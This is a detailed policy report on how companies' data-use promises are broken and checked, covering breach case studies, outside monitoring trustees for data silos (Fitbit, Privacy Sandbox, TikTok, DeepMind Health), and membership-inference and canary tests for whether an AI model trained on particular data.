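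Reviewers sometimes approve a product despite knowing that they lack assurance of its security. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that federal evaluators complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for another Microsoft cloud product. The company had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers. The evaluators had not detected a breach, but they lacked the evidence to rule one out. The government authorised the product even though its reviewers could not vouch for its security.

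### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Three weeks later the security firm NowSecure (2025) published an analysis of the iPhone app that listed data sharing with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among its risks. A second firm found references to ByteDance services in the Android app, according to the BBC's *DeepSeek 'shared user data' with TikTok owner ByteDance*.

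*How South Korea uncovered DeepSeek's hidden data pipeline to ByteDance* (Lee, 2025) reports that the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, soon confirmed the connection "through technical analysis of proxy servers". A proxy server relays traffic between a device and the internet, so an investigator can use one to record where an app sends data.

NowSecure could not tell from these tests whether ByteDance was using the data or only providing cloud services, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In February, the regulator still did not know what data DeepSeek had transferred or how much. DeepSeek then handed over documents about its overseas transfers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). In April, the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent the text of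 users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the regulator's estimate that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users. That is about 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it may count regular users many times. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The regulator replied that this did not require sending users' prompts to Volcano, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

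The regulator also found that DeepSeek trained on users' prompts without letting them opt out. DeepSeek added an opt-out in March. It benefited from cooperating. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that the service resumed within ten weeks, whereas Italy had banned it after receiving inadequate answers.

### Who found the breaches

The table measures each delay from the start of the known problem until the public learned of it. Some people inside the companies knew much earlier.

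| Case | Promise or statement | Check in place | Source of discovery | Delay | Penalty or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Facebook cannot reliably match accounts | EU merger review | WhatsApp's own new terms | 2 years | €110 million |
| Twitter | Contact details are for security | FTC order of 2011 | Twitter's disclosure | 6 years | $150 million |
| Uber | Specialists continuously monitor staff access | Uber's own monitoring | FTC investigation, after press reports of misuse | About 2 years | 20 years of audits |
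| Ring | Cameras keep homes secure; staff may not misuse videos | Staff rules, with little monitoring | Colleagues, then the press | About 19 months (2 months inside Ring) | $5.8 million; deletion of some data and models |
| Microsoft | Screened staff supervise unscreened staff | Yearly assessments and government review | Journalists, helped by insiders | About 9 years | Ban on the practice |
| DeepSeek | Privacy policy omitted the transfers | Regulator's questions after launch | Tests by security firms and the regulator | 3 weeks | Recommendation to delete prompts |

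In Ring's case, the deletion also covered algorithms derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023).

Of the six cases, the company itself revealed two, and journalists, colleagues, a technical test and a regulator's investigation revealed one each. Scheduled audits revealed none. These counts are simplified. ProPublica relied on insiders for much of its Microsoft story, so people who worked in or near the company were important in two cases. Uber made its monitoring promise in response to journalists' reporting.

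DeepSeek's breach came to light much faster than the others, probably because the data left through an app that anyone could install and test. Outside researchers cannot observe a chat log being copied between two servers inside a company. None of the six discoveries depended on showing that a particular person's data was in a model's training data.

### Missing cases

Six cases can't establish how often audits detect breaches. Even in a random sample of six, finding none that an audit had uncovered would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with audits uncovering as many as 39% of all breaches. These six are instead well-known cases, chosen partly because official documents or detailed reporting exist, and five of them involve large American companies.

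The public record also underrepresents breaches found by auditors. A journalist who finds a breach publishes it, but an auditor usually tells the client, which may fix the problem quietly. Suppose audits find 30 breaches and two become public, while journalists find five and publish them all. Journalists would then appear to have found more than twice as many breaches as auditors, although auditors had found six times as many as journalists. The redactions in Protiviti's 2021 report on Facebook have a similar effect.

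The table leaves out breaches that nobody has found. The FTC, for example, considers it highly likely that other Ring staff watched videos without anyone noticing. The delays it lists probably understate how long breaches stay hidden, because a breach that began in 2016 and is still secret can't appear in it. The table also excludes the Copenhagen and Codex disputes of 2026, since nobody has established that Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise.

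A regulator could get better figures by choosing a set of companies in advance, checking all of them and publishing how many breaches it found. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner completed compliance checks on the use of AI at 60 organisations in May 2026, according to PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026). In a programme of that kind, the number of organisations checked is at least known, which is necessary for calculating a breach rate. If whistleblowers or journalists later exposed breaches at the same organisations, the regulator could estimate how many its own checks had missed.

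### Deception and ignorance

In some of the six cases the company knew its statement was false, and in others it didn't know its own systems well enough to realize this. Several cases are hard to classify.

The WhatsApp case is closest to a knowing falsehood. The European Commission found that Facebook staff knew about the matching and that the company understood its relevance, but it called the conduct "at least negligent", which left open whether anyone intended to deceive. Uber's year of silence about the stolen data is hard to explain as ignorance, since it had paid the attackers. The company's lapse in monitoring could have begun as neglect, although somebody must have known that the system monitored only a few accounts.

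Microsoft knew where its engineers worked. Whether it deceived the government depends on how much an official should have understood from the phrase "non-screened personnel". It was accurate, but a reader could easily have missed what it meant in practice.

Ring did not know who had watched its customers' videos, because it had not monitored access properly. Twitter also suggested that it had been unaware of the problem. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said that contact details "may have been inadvertently used for advertising", in a statement quoted by the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*. This is plausible if one team collected the contact details and another built advertising tools on the same database, but a company that had known would say the same thing.

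DeepSeek's privacy policy omitted data transfers that took place. It also listed the collection of users' typing rhythms, though the company says it had never collected them. At least the second error looks like careless drafting, since a company that wanted to hide its practices would have little reason to invent an intrusive one.

If a company breaks a promise because it doesn't understand its own systems, its managers can answer every question honestly and still be wrong, so a regulator needs logs, data lineage records and tests. If the company is hiding something, some of its staff probably know, and interviews or internal messages may reveal it. Whistleblowers are therefore better able to expose deception than to expose an accidental data flow that nobody has noticed.

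### Protecting people who report, and correcting old statements

Protection against dismissal would help people such as the escort who spoke to ProPublica anonymously for fear of professional repercussions. It has to cover contractors, because many of the people who saw the problems at Microsoft worked for staffing firms. AI developers also use outside staff, so a law that protected only direct employees could miss some of the people who handle conversations.

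However, a report has to reach someone who will act on it. A supervisor at Ring initially dismissed a correct report, and the inspector general sent Schiller's complaint back to the management of the agency that had accepted Microsoft's plan. Staff need a way to reach a regulator without going through their managers, and the regulator needs technical experts who can judge their reports. Insiders can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a regulator should treat a report mainly as a guide to which logs and systems to examine. The company should have to preserve those records as soon as the regulator asks.

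Reports could also be more useful if staff knew what their employer had promised. A Ring engineer could recognise spying without reading a policy, but an engineer at an AI developer who sees a table of chat topics on a research server may not know that the company has told customers it keeps such data separate from research.

Companies could be required to correct earlier statements. Facebook's statement about matching accounts stood uncorrected for two years, and Uber left its monitoring promise online after the monitoring had lapsed. An AI developer that tells a regulator it doesn't train on customers' chats should have to correct the statement within a fixed time if it finds an exception or if a new product makes the statement false. To make this workable, the company would keep a list of its statements to customers and regulators, and a named person would be responsible for checking each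 one before a relevant system changes.

Heavy fines can discourage such corrections. Suppose a company thinks a breach has a one-in-five chance of being discovered, and that the fine would be €100 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of €20 million, so confessing saves money only if the regulator reduces the fine by more than 80%. If better whistleblower protection and testing raised the chance of discovery to three in five, a reduction of just over 40% would be enough. This calculation leaves out the customers a company might lose by confessing and any extra penalty for concealment. The Commission took Facebook's cooperation into account when it set the WhatsApp fine, but Facebook cooperated only after the Commission had brought its case. A discount meant to speed up detection should be much larger for companies that come forward before anyone asks.

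## Data silos watched by an outside monitor

Scheduled audits uncovered none of the six breaches described above, and people inside the companies sometimes knew of a problem long before anyone else. Alternatively, an outside firm can work alongside a company's engineers and monitor the data all year. Google, TikTok and DeepMind have accepted some version of this.

A data silo is a store of data that a company keeps apart from its other data. Rules and software let only certain staff and programs read it, and only for certain purposes. A silo therefore combines data separation, access control and a use restriction. It is weaker than noninterference because a statistic computed inside the silo may still influence a decision outside it.

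A monitoring trustee is an outside firm that checks a company's compliance with its commitments and reports to the authority. Trustees are common in competition cases, where a company often makes promises about its conduct over several years in return for approval of a deal.

Continuous monitoring can catch breaches that a periodic opinion would miss. Suppose an engineer connects a store of customer chats to a training system for nine days, then removes the connection. An assessor who examines the live system on one random day in every 90 has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. A monitor that receives a record of every connection will see it, provided the connection passes through equipment that the monitor watches. The assessor might still find the connection in the logs later, if the company kept them. Monitoring also needs technical staff who can recognise from a log entry or a piece of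 code that a connection was forbidden.

### Fitbit data and Google's advertising

In 2020, Google was trying to buy Fitbit, which makes wristbands that record exercise, sleep and heart rate. European officials worried that Google would use this data to personalise its advertising, according to Linklaters' *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*. The European Commission approved the purchase that December on condition that Google fully comply with a set of commitments.

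Google promised to keep health data in a silo separate from the data it uses for advertising, and to let users decide whether its other services could use their health data. According to EU Reporter, the commitments last ten years, and the European Commission may extend the one on advertising by up to ten more. The trustee that monitors the commitments can demand access to Google's records, staff, facilities and technical information. It can also share its reports with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), so a privacy regulator can learn of problems found through a competition case.

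The European Commission approved the London branch of ING Bank as monitoring trustee in January 2021, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021). These documents set out ING's strong powers but not its tests or findings, so Fitbit users have little basis for judging how well it has used those powers. The commitments have about four years left to run.

### The Privacy Sandbox

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published more about a second Google silo. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with its own advertising tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. Third-party cookies are small files that let companies track people from one website to another. Rivals feared that they would lose data while Google kept its own.

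Google gave the CMA legally binding commitments in February 2022. It promised not to use certain data in specified ways, not to design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, and not to get around either promise. The CMA (2022) approved Google's appointment of ING as trustee the following month. ING could appoint technical experts with the CMA's approval.

According to one of the first CMA progress reports, Google had tagged data from advertisers and publishers for additional protection and had written guidelines on which contacts between its Chrome and advertising teams were allowed. The guidelines resembled Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall, except that they applied to conversations as well as files.

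ING then brought in S-RM, a security consultancy, as technical expert. According to a later CMA report, S-RM's main tasks were to analyse data access and flows within Google's systems and to ensure that robust access controls were in place. A compliance table in a CMA report (2023) shows that by early 2023 the monitors were analysing Google's proposed data controls, examining internal documents and logs, and testing how Google made decisions about the Sandbox. Unlike a firm that visits every two years, a monitor already in place can compare the minutes of a decision with what engineers did in the following weeks.

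That table rated Google compliant on the promise not to favour itself. In a report on the middle of 2024, the CMA (2024) wrote that the trustee had not told it about any breach of the promises the trustee was monitoring. This is better evidence than PwC's opinions on Facebook, because the monitors had technical staff and access to logs. But the CMA published mainly ratings and short descriptions of the work, so outsiders can't tell which tests S-RM ran on the data controls or how many systems those tests covered.

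The absence of reported breaches also reveals little about how well Google would have kept to the restrictions on its internal use of data, because they never fully applied. According to a CMA (2023) blog post, they were to take effect once Chrome had removed third-party cookies. In July 2024, Google announced that it would no longer block those cookies. In June 2025, the CMA gave notice that it intended to release Google from the commitments, according to Slaughter and May, and they ended later that year. The monitors had spent much of their time preparing to enforce the restrictions.

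### TikTok, Oracle and American data

TikTok's silos were meant to keep data from its parent company, ByteDance, which is based in China. American politicians feared that the Chinese government could obtain data on US users through ByteDance's staff. TikTok responded with Project Texas, which cost more than $1 billion. The company offered to store US data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code, according to Fortune (2026).

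The software company Oracle hosted the data and monitored the system. Net Influencer reported TikTok's claims that Oracle had continuous access to analyse the platform, including its video recommendation algorithm, and that data could leave the store only through monitored gateways.

TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that staff in China would lose access to US data once the project was complete. The Wall Street Journal later reported that TikTok was still giving US data to ByteDance staff, according to Social Media Today. In a court filing described by Fortune (2024), the US government said that TikTok employees had sent sensitive user data through Lark, an internal messaging system, and that the data had ended up on servers in China. The filing gives only one side of a lawsuit, but data could plausibly leak this way in any company. A gateway around a database can record an employee's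 permitted query without revealing that the employee then pasted the answer into a message.

Project Texas did not satisfy Congress, which passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. A joint venture took over that business in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15% each, as Fortune (2025) reported when TikTok agreed to the deal. According to a statement published by Silver Lake, the venture promises to retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data inside Oracle's cloud and to review its source code continuously with Oracle's help.

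Oracle therefore stores the data, helps to check the code and owns part of the company it is checking. In a May 2026 letter to Oracle, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained that, more than four months after the deal closed, the venture had disclosed little about how it was protecting users. ByteDance may have less influence now that its stake is smaller, but outsiders can't judge from that whether the silo works.

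### TikTok, NCC Group and European data

In 2023, TikTok began a similar programme in Europe called Project Clover. It stores European users' data by default in a separate "enclave" behind security gateways. Employees in China are not allowed to access restricted data there, such as phone numbers and IP addresses, but they can access some other data after software has removed or disguised identifying details.

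The British security company NCC Group (2023) announced in September 2023 that it would audit the controls, monitor data flows and report incidents. TikTok (2024) says that NCC Group has since inspected the gateways' source code and that it began monitoring the gateways continuously in October 2024. According to NCC Group, a separate team reviews what authorised TikTok staff do with their access. This review goes further than checking permissions, because an employee with a valid reason to open a file can still misuse it.

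NCC Group has also tested TikTok's phone apps and website from the outside. NCC Group's *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (2025) describes tests of what user data they collected, whether TikTok's privacy policy listed it, and where the apps sent it. Like the tests of DeepSeek's app, these can detect data leaving a phone but not later copying inside the company. TikTok reported that NCC Group had encountered no incidents and found no critical vulnerabilities during an early period of the project.

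The DPC began investigating TikTok in September 2021. In a decision of 30 April 2025, it fined the company €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of European data to China unless it complied with EU law within six months. TikTok had stored the data outside China, mainly in Singapore and the United States, but let staff in China open it remotely, which the DPC treated as a transfer. The decision covered July 2020 to May 2023, before NCC Group's appointment, so it did not assess NCC Group's monitoring.

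The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) found that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that data opened by its staff in China had protection equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok had argued that the Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data stored abroad. The DPC replied that the data was on computers in China whenever staff there opened it. According to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), encryption and access controls did not solve the problem because they only keep out people without permission. A government could still get the data by ordering an authorised employee to hand it over. A monitor could therefore correctly report that every access was authorised and still miss this risk.

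Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store European data in China, but in February 2025 it discovered that some had been on servers there. It moved the data to Singapore on 21 March, deleted the Chinese copies on 26 March, and informed the DPC on 9 April, according to PPC Land. By then, the DPC had already sent its draft decision to other European regulators and could no longer examine the original copies on the Chinese servers. Its decision therefore dealt only with remote access.

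The DPC credits TikTok with the discovery and doesn't mention NCC Group. In July 2025, it opened a second inquiry, which covers the storage in China and TikTok's duty to cooperate (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers*, 2025). Whether TikTok concealed the storage or didn't know of it, the DPC had spent more than three years investigating an incomplete description of the system.

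TikTok appealed against the first decision. Writing for the company, Grahn (2025) objected in *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers* that the DPC had not properly considered Project Clover, and said that TikTok had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European data. In November 2025, Ireland's High Court suspended the ban on transfers until it decided the appeal. Mulcahy (2025) noted in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* that, by the DPC's own evidence, the level of risk was unknown. The Supreme Court kept the suspension in place in April 2026, according to RTÉ.

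In June 2026, the High Court upheld the findings against TikTok but cancelled the orders to stop the transfers and sent that question back to the DPC. Arthur Cox (2026) explains that the DPC had refused to consider one expert opinion on Chinese law and had dismissed Project Clover's privacy measures without giving a basis. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that the fine stands, but according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the court left the amount to a further judgment. TikTok may continue the transfers while the DPC reconsiders.

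Under the High Court's reasoning, a regulator can establish a breach by showing a gap in a company's own assessment, without having to prove that the company's safeguards fail. But if the company produces evidence from an outside monitor, the regulator has to explain why that evidence is insufficient.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, chose its own monitors. It launched a health division in February 2016 and appointed nine unpaid reviewers, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. DeepMind promised never to link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services.

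The reviewers met quarterly and published a report each year. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised DeepMind for giving the reviewers unfettered access, their own budget and freedom from non-disclosure agreements. Few of the other monitors described here could speak so freely. The panel's second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) linked to DeepMind's agreements with four hospital organisations, so readers could check the terms.

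The reviewers concluded in 2017 that "as far as we can ascertain" DeepMind Health did not share its data with Google, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). They added that people might still suspect it of doing so, now or in the future. A year later, they asked for more openness about how the company would make money, and raised questions about its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about the risk of a monopoly.

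The law firm Linklaters also examined Streams. In July 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records. The trust had to commission an audit and hired Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Linklaters assessed the hospital's legal basis for using the app, while the panel had examined whether data reached Google. Neither review could determine who would run Streams a few years later.

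In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google itself, and the move was complete by September 2019. Google reportedly disbanded the panel. Members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Their doubts about access are hard to reconcile with Shah's description. Unlimited permission to ask questions may not help nine part-time reviewers much if they don't know which system to ask about.

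### When the owner changes

The reviewers' 2017 finding was probably true, and the team's later move to Google doesn't disprove it. Hospitals still controlled the records, and Google could have kept the promise not to link them to its other products. But the reviewers had described DeepMind as a separate legal entity within Google's group, and that separation no longer protected anyone once Google employed the team.

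A true statement about present systems generally doesn't bind a future owner. Suppose an AI developer tells a regulator in March that its research computers cannot reach its stored chats. In June, an advertising company buys the developer and connects the two systems. The March statement was accurate, and an audit that month would have confirmed it. The buyer has broken no promise unless someone had promised that the systems would stay separate.

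Two mergers reviewed by the European Commission show how a statement about technical limits differs from a commitment about data use. Facebook's 2014 statement about WhatsApp accounts covered only what was technically possible at the time. In 2020, the Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on the condition that Google limit its use of health data for ten years. That commitment forbids Google to use the data for advertising, even if its engineers find new ways to combine it.

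A regulator could require similar commitments from an AI developer before any sale. The commitments should bind whoever later controls the data, and the monitor should stay in place until the regulator releases it. They also need to cover reorganisations within a corporate group. DeepMind already belonged to Google when the Streams team moved, so a rule that applied only to sales would not have covered that move. If a new owner can't or won't accept the commitments, the developer would have to delete the data before handing over the systems.

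### Cost, capture and secrecy

Project Clover will cost TikTok €12 billion over ten years, or about €7 a year for each of its 175 million European users. Most of this probably pays for things such as data centres, not monitoring. An AI developer that already stores its chats separately could spend far less. Twenty outside engineers at €300,000 each would cost €6 million a year, which is small for a leading AI developer but could be too much for a start-up. The regulator could require permanent monitors only for the developers that hold the most data.

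The risk of capture is harder to estimate. A monitor that depends on a company for income, or works with its staff every day, may come to see problems as the company does. Some monitoring arrangements make this more likely than others.

| Monitor | How it got the role | Other ties | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING, for Fitbit | Approved by the European Commission | Also Google's trustee for the Privacy Sandbox | Its powers and term |
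| ING and S-RM, for the Privacy Sandbox | ING appointed by Google, S-RM by ING, with CMA approval | ING was also the Fitbit trustee | Ratings and summaries from the CMA |
| Oracle, for TikTok in the US | Chosen by TikTok, kept under the 2026 deal | Stores the data and owns 15% of the venture | Very little, according to Senator Markey |
| NCC Group, for TikTok in Europe | Hired by TikTok | Helps to run the gateways it checks | Summaries of some tests |
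| DeepMind's reviewers | Invited by DeepMind | None comparable | Yearly reports |

NCC Group's position is an example of self-review. TikTok's *Project Clover*, a paper for the Danish parliament, says that NCC Group would co-manage the gateways and enforce the access controls. This role gives NCC Group detailed knowledge and lets it stop a suspicious request immediately. But if the gateways let the wrong people through, NCC Group would have to report its own mistake. A company could avoid this by having one firm run the gateways and another test them.

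Secrecy is partly justified because a full report on Google's access controls would help an attacker, and a monitor may need to see trade secrets to do its job. The DeepMind reviewers could publish freely, but they had less technical support than ING. A monitor can give the authority a complete report and publish a shorter one that lists the systems it tested, the number of tests and failures, and any systems it could not access. Readers could then distinguish "no breach found in 5,000 tests" from "no breach reported".

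Permanent monitoring is probably worth these costs when a promise concerns data flows that outsiders can't observe. S-RM worked inside Google's systems, which gave it a view that no yearly questionnaire could have. Still, none of these five cases includes a published example of a monitor catching a serious breach of a silo. The silos may have worked, or the monitors may have missed breaches or reported them privately.

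### Adapting it to AI training

An AI developer could build a gateway between its chat store and the systems that prepare training data. Every job that reads chats would have to pass through it, and the gateway would send a record of each job directly to the monitor, so the developer could not edit the record first. Google's method of tagging advertisers' data would also work for chats. The monitor could compare the gateway's records with the company's lineage graph, and plant marked chats to test both.

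The monitor would also have to look for routes around the gateway, as the Lark case suggests. An engineer investigating a bug might paste a customer's conversation into an internal message. If the company later trains a coding model on its staff's messages, the conversation ends up in the training data even though no job read the chat store. S-RM's work at Google is a useful precedent because it covered decisions as well as software. An AI monitor could attend the meetings where staff choose the data for a new model and ask where each dataset came from.

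The monitor should check the list of datasets before training starts, and again whenever the developer adds one. TikTok needed only days to move and delete the files it found in China, but a developer can't remove a document from finished model weights so easily, and retraining a large model may be very expensive. If the monitor finds forbidden data, the developer should have to report it at once and keep a sealed copy for the regulator. TikTok had deleted its copies two weeks before the DPC heard of them.

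The commitments should also apply from a fixed date. The Privacy Sandbox restrictions depended on a change to Chrome that Google could postpone and eventually abandon. A promise to separate chats "once the new data platform is ready" would have the same weakness.

A monitor that can open every conversation is itself a risk to customers. For most checks, it needs only the labels, the job records and digital fingerprints of the files. The fingerprints show whether two files are identical without revealing their contents. When the monitor has to read conversations, for example to check whether staff have labelled them correctly, it could read a small random sample on the developer's premises, with its access logged for the regulator to inspect.

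## Testing a model for data it should not have seen

A monitor inside a company can inspect files and computing jobs, but Mestre and Buckmaster, like most people who suspect that a developer has trained on their work, had access only to the finished model. Training leaves faint traces in a model's weights, and for about a decade researchers have tried to use those traces as evidence of what a model was trained on. Others have looked for ways to check the records of the training run, which a regulator could demand but an ordinary customer could not.

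### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes an early version. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions on its training items differ from those on other items. They found that models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable.

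With a language model, an inspector usually starts from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text x made of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the average loss is

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the texts in the dataset, so a low loss suggests that x may have been one of them.

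However, some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict and have a low loss in almost any model. The inspector therefore compares the result with those of reference models, similar models trained without x. Suppose the reference models have an average loss of 2.9 on a biologist's unpublished page, and the model under test has a loss of 2.6. The page's score is the difference, 0.3.

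The inspector must then decide how high a score counts as a positive result. This threshold determines the false-positive rate, which is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags. To set the rate at 1%, the inspector scores 1,000 texts that were not in the training data and chooses the threshold that only ten exceed. If that threshold is 0.4, the test doesn't flag the biologist's page. At a 5% rate, the threshold might be 0.25, which would flag the page along with 50 of the 1,000 texts.

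A stronger test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), also uses reference models trained on x. The inspector compares how often each kind of model produces a loss close to the observed one. If such a loss is ten times as common among models trained on x, that is fairly good evidence that the developer used x. The test is expensive because it requires training so many models.

### Results on language models

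In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of web texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half the models. They used 128 reference models for most experiments.

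LiRA's success was measured as the probability that it gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the dataset. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When the models were trained on each text only once, as is common in large training runs, the results ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. LiRA was clearly better than guessing, but far too weak to settle a dispute about whether a model was trained on a particular document.

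Even the highest scores were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as training data for one model, 713 were in fact training data. Half of the texts in the pool were training data. If only one in ten suspected texts had been, evidence of the same strength would have been right about 22% of the time. Retraining the same model with its data in a different order could also reverse the verdict on an individual text.

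Text was easier to detect when the model had trained on it more than once. In one comparison, the detection score was 0.744 for a model trained twice on half the data and 0.620 for a model trained once on all of it. Texts from late in training also tended to be easier to detect. A developer that trains repeatedly on a small set of chats near the end of the process may therefore leave clearer evidence than one that scatters them through the main run. Hayes and colleagues tested models much smaller than today's leading ones. Within that range, larger models were easier to test when the dataset stayed the same size, but not consistently so when it grew in proportion to the model.

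Tests that use no reference models need less computation, but they often barely beat guessing. Some earlier work reported scores of around 0.8 for these tests, but it compared older training texts with texts written after the model's data was collected. A test can separate those two groups by their dates and topics without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Researchers have since designed comparisons that control for such differences, including the benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the OLMo 2 model.

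### Why a high score is not proof

The 1% false-positive rate in the example came from 1,000 other texts. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this is the wrong rate. A judge needs to know how often a model that had not trained on this particular text would produce such a score anyway:

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained without x,

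where T is the score and S is the set of scores that count as positive. To estimate this, somebody would have to train the developer's model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the dataset or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model even once is extremely expensive.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how an inspector could underestimate a test's false-positive rate. Suppose a model that was not trained on a text x has a loss of 0 or 1 on it with equal probability, and always has a loss of 1 on other texts outside the dataset. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly implicate the developer half the time, but an inspector who estimated the false-positive rate from the other texts would get zero.

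Comparing a published text with its own unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can learn about the published text from what other people write about it. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about them.

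A private draft is less exposed to this problem, since nobody can quote it. But the Copenhagen group may have described its enzymes in similar words in earlier papers. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often wrongly flag items that closely resemble training data. A developer accused because of such a test could reasonably reply that its model had trained on a similar paper instead.

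A test too weak to serve as proof can still help an investigation. A regulator could use high scores to decide which records to request first, because a false alarm at that stage wastes only some staff time.

Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of stronger evidence, including extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long and unusual passage. A chance match is very unlikely if there are many plausible continuations and the inspector tries few prompts. But extraction misses a lot of training data. Among the 713 training texts that Hayes and colleagues had correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Another option is watermarking, in which a writer's software uses certain words slightly more often, according to a secret random key. An inspector later checks whether the model's output also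 uses them more often. This can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique random text that someone plants in data to detect whether a model is later trained on it. To test a promise to keep business chats out of training, an inspector could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, put it in a chat on an ordinary business account, and leave the other 999 unused. When the developer releases its next model, the inspector measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

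If the chat had no influence on the model, the planted string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, if the inspector counts any rank in the top k of N as a positive result, the false-positive rate is at most k/N.

This solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified, because the inspector no longer needs to know how models trained without the string behave. The randomness comes from the inspector's draw, so although a particular model might happen to predict one of the strings unusually well, the draw was unlikely to pick that one. The calculation is valid only if every string was equally likely to be chosen and the choice affected nothing else in the training data. A string that looks like meaningless code is suitable because nobody has a reason to repeat it.

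Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the inspector plants 20 canaries, each drawn independently from its own list, and eight of them land in the top 5% of their lists. Chance alone would put about one there. The probability of eight or more is

Σⱼ₌₈²⁰ C(20, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95²⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million, where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j canaries out of 20. The other 12 canaries need not have left any trace.

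The inspector has to set the rule before looking at the results. Testing 50 models that never saw the data, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for each, gives about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Trying several scoring methods and reporting the best one also raises the chance of a false alarm. The inspector should also run the model directly, because a company that measured the losses itself could search its chat logs for the 1,000 strings, find the planted one and report a false loss that looks harmless.

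Canaries can't help with data that a customer has already handed over, and neither Mestre nor Buckmaster is known to have planted any. A positive result shows that a canary reached the training data but not how it got there, so the regulator would still need the company's records to find that out.

### Why finding nothing proves little

If none of the 20 canaries stands out, the company may have kept its promise, or it may have filtered the canaries out of its data. Developers often remove text that looks like gibberish, and such a filter could delete a canary while keeping the rest of the chat.

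The model may also have trained on the canaries without memorising them well enough for the test to detect. If training raised a canary's chance of landing in the top 5% of its list from 5% to 15%, eight or more out of 20 would land there only about 0.6% of the time, and the inspector would almost certainly miss the breach. More canaries would fix this. With 400, about 20 would land in the top 5% by chance, compared with about 60 if the model had trained on them, a difference that is hard to miss.

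Adding more canaries doesn't help if the company paraphrases the chats before training on them. A program that summarises a conversation about an enzyme will keep the information about the enzyme and drop the random string. Canaries are also unlikely to survive in other derived data, such as topic counts or the number sequences in the subliminal learning experiments.

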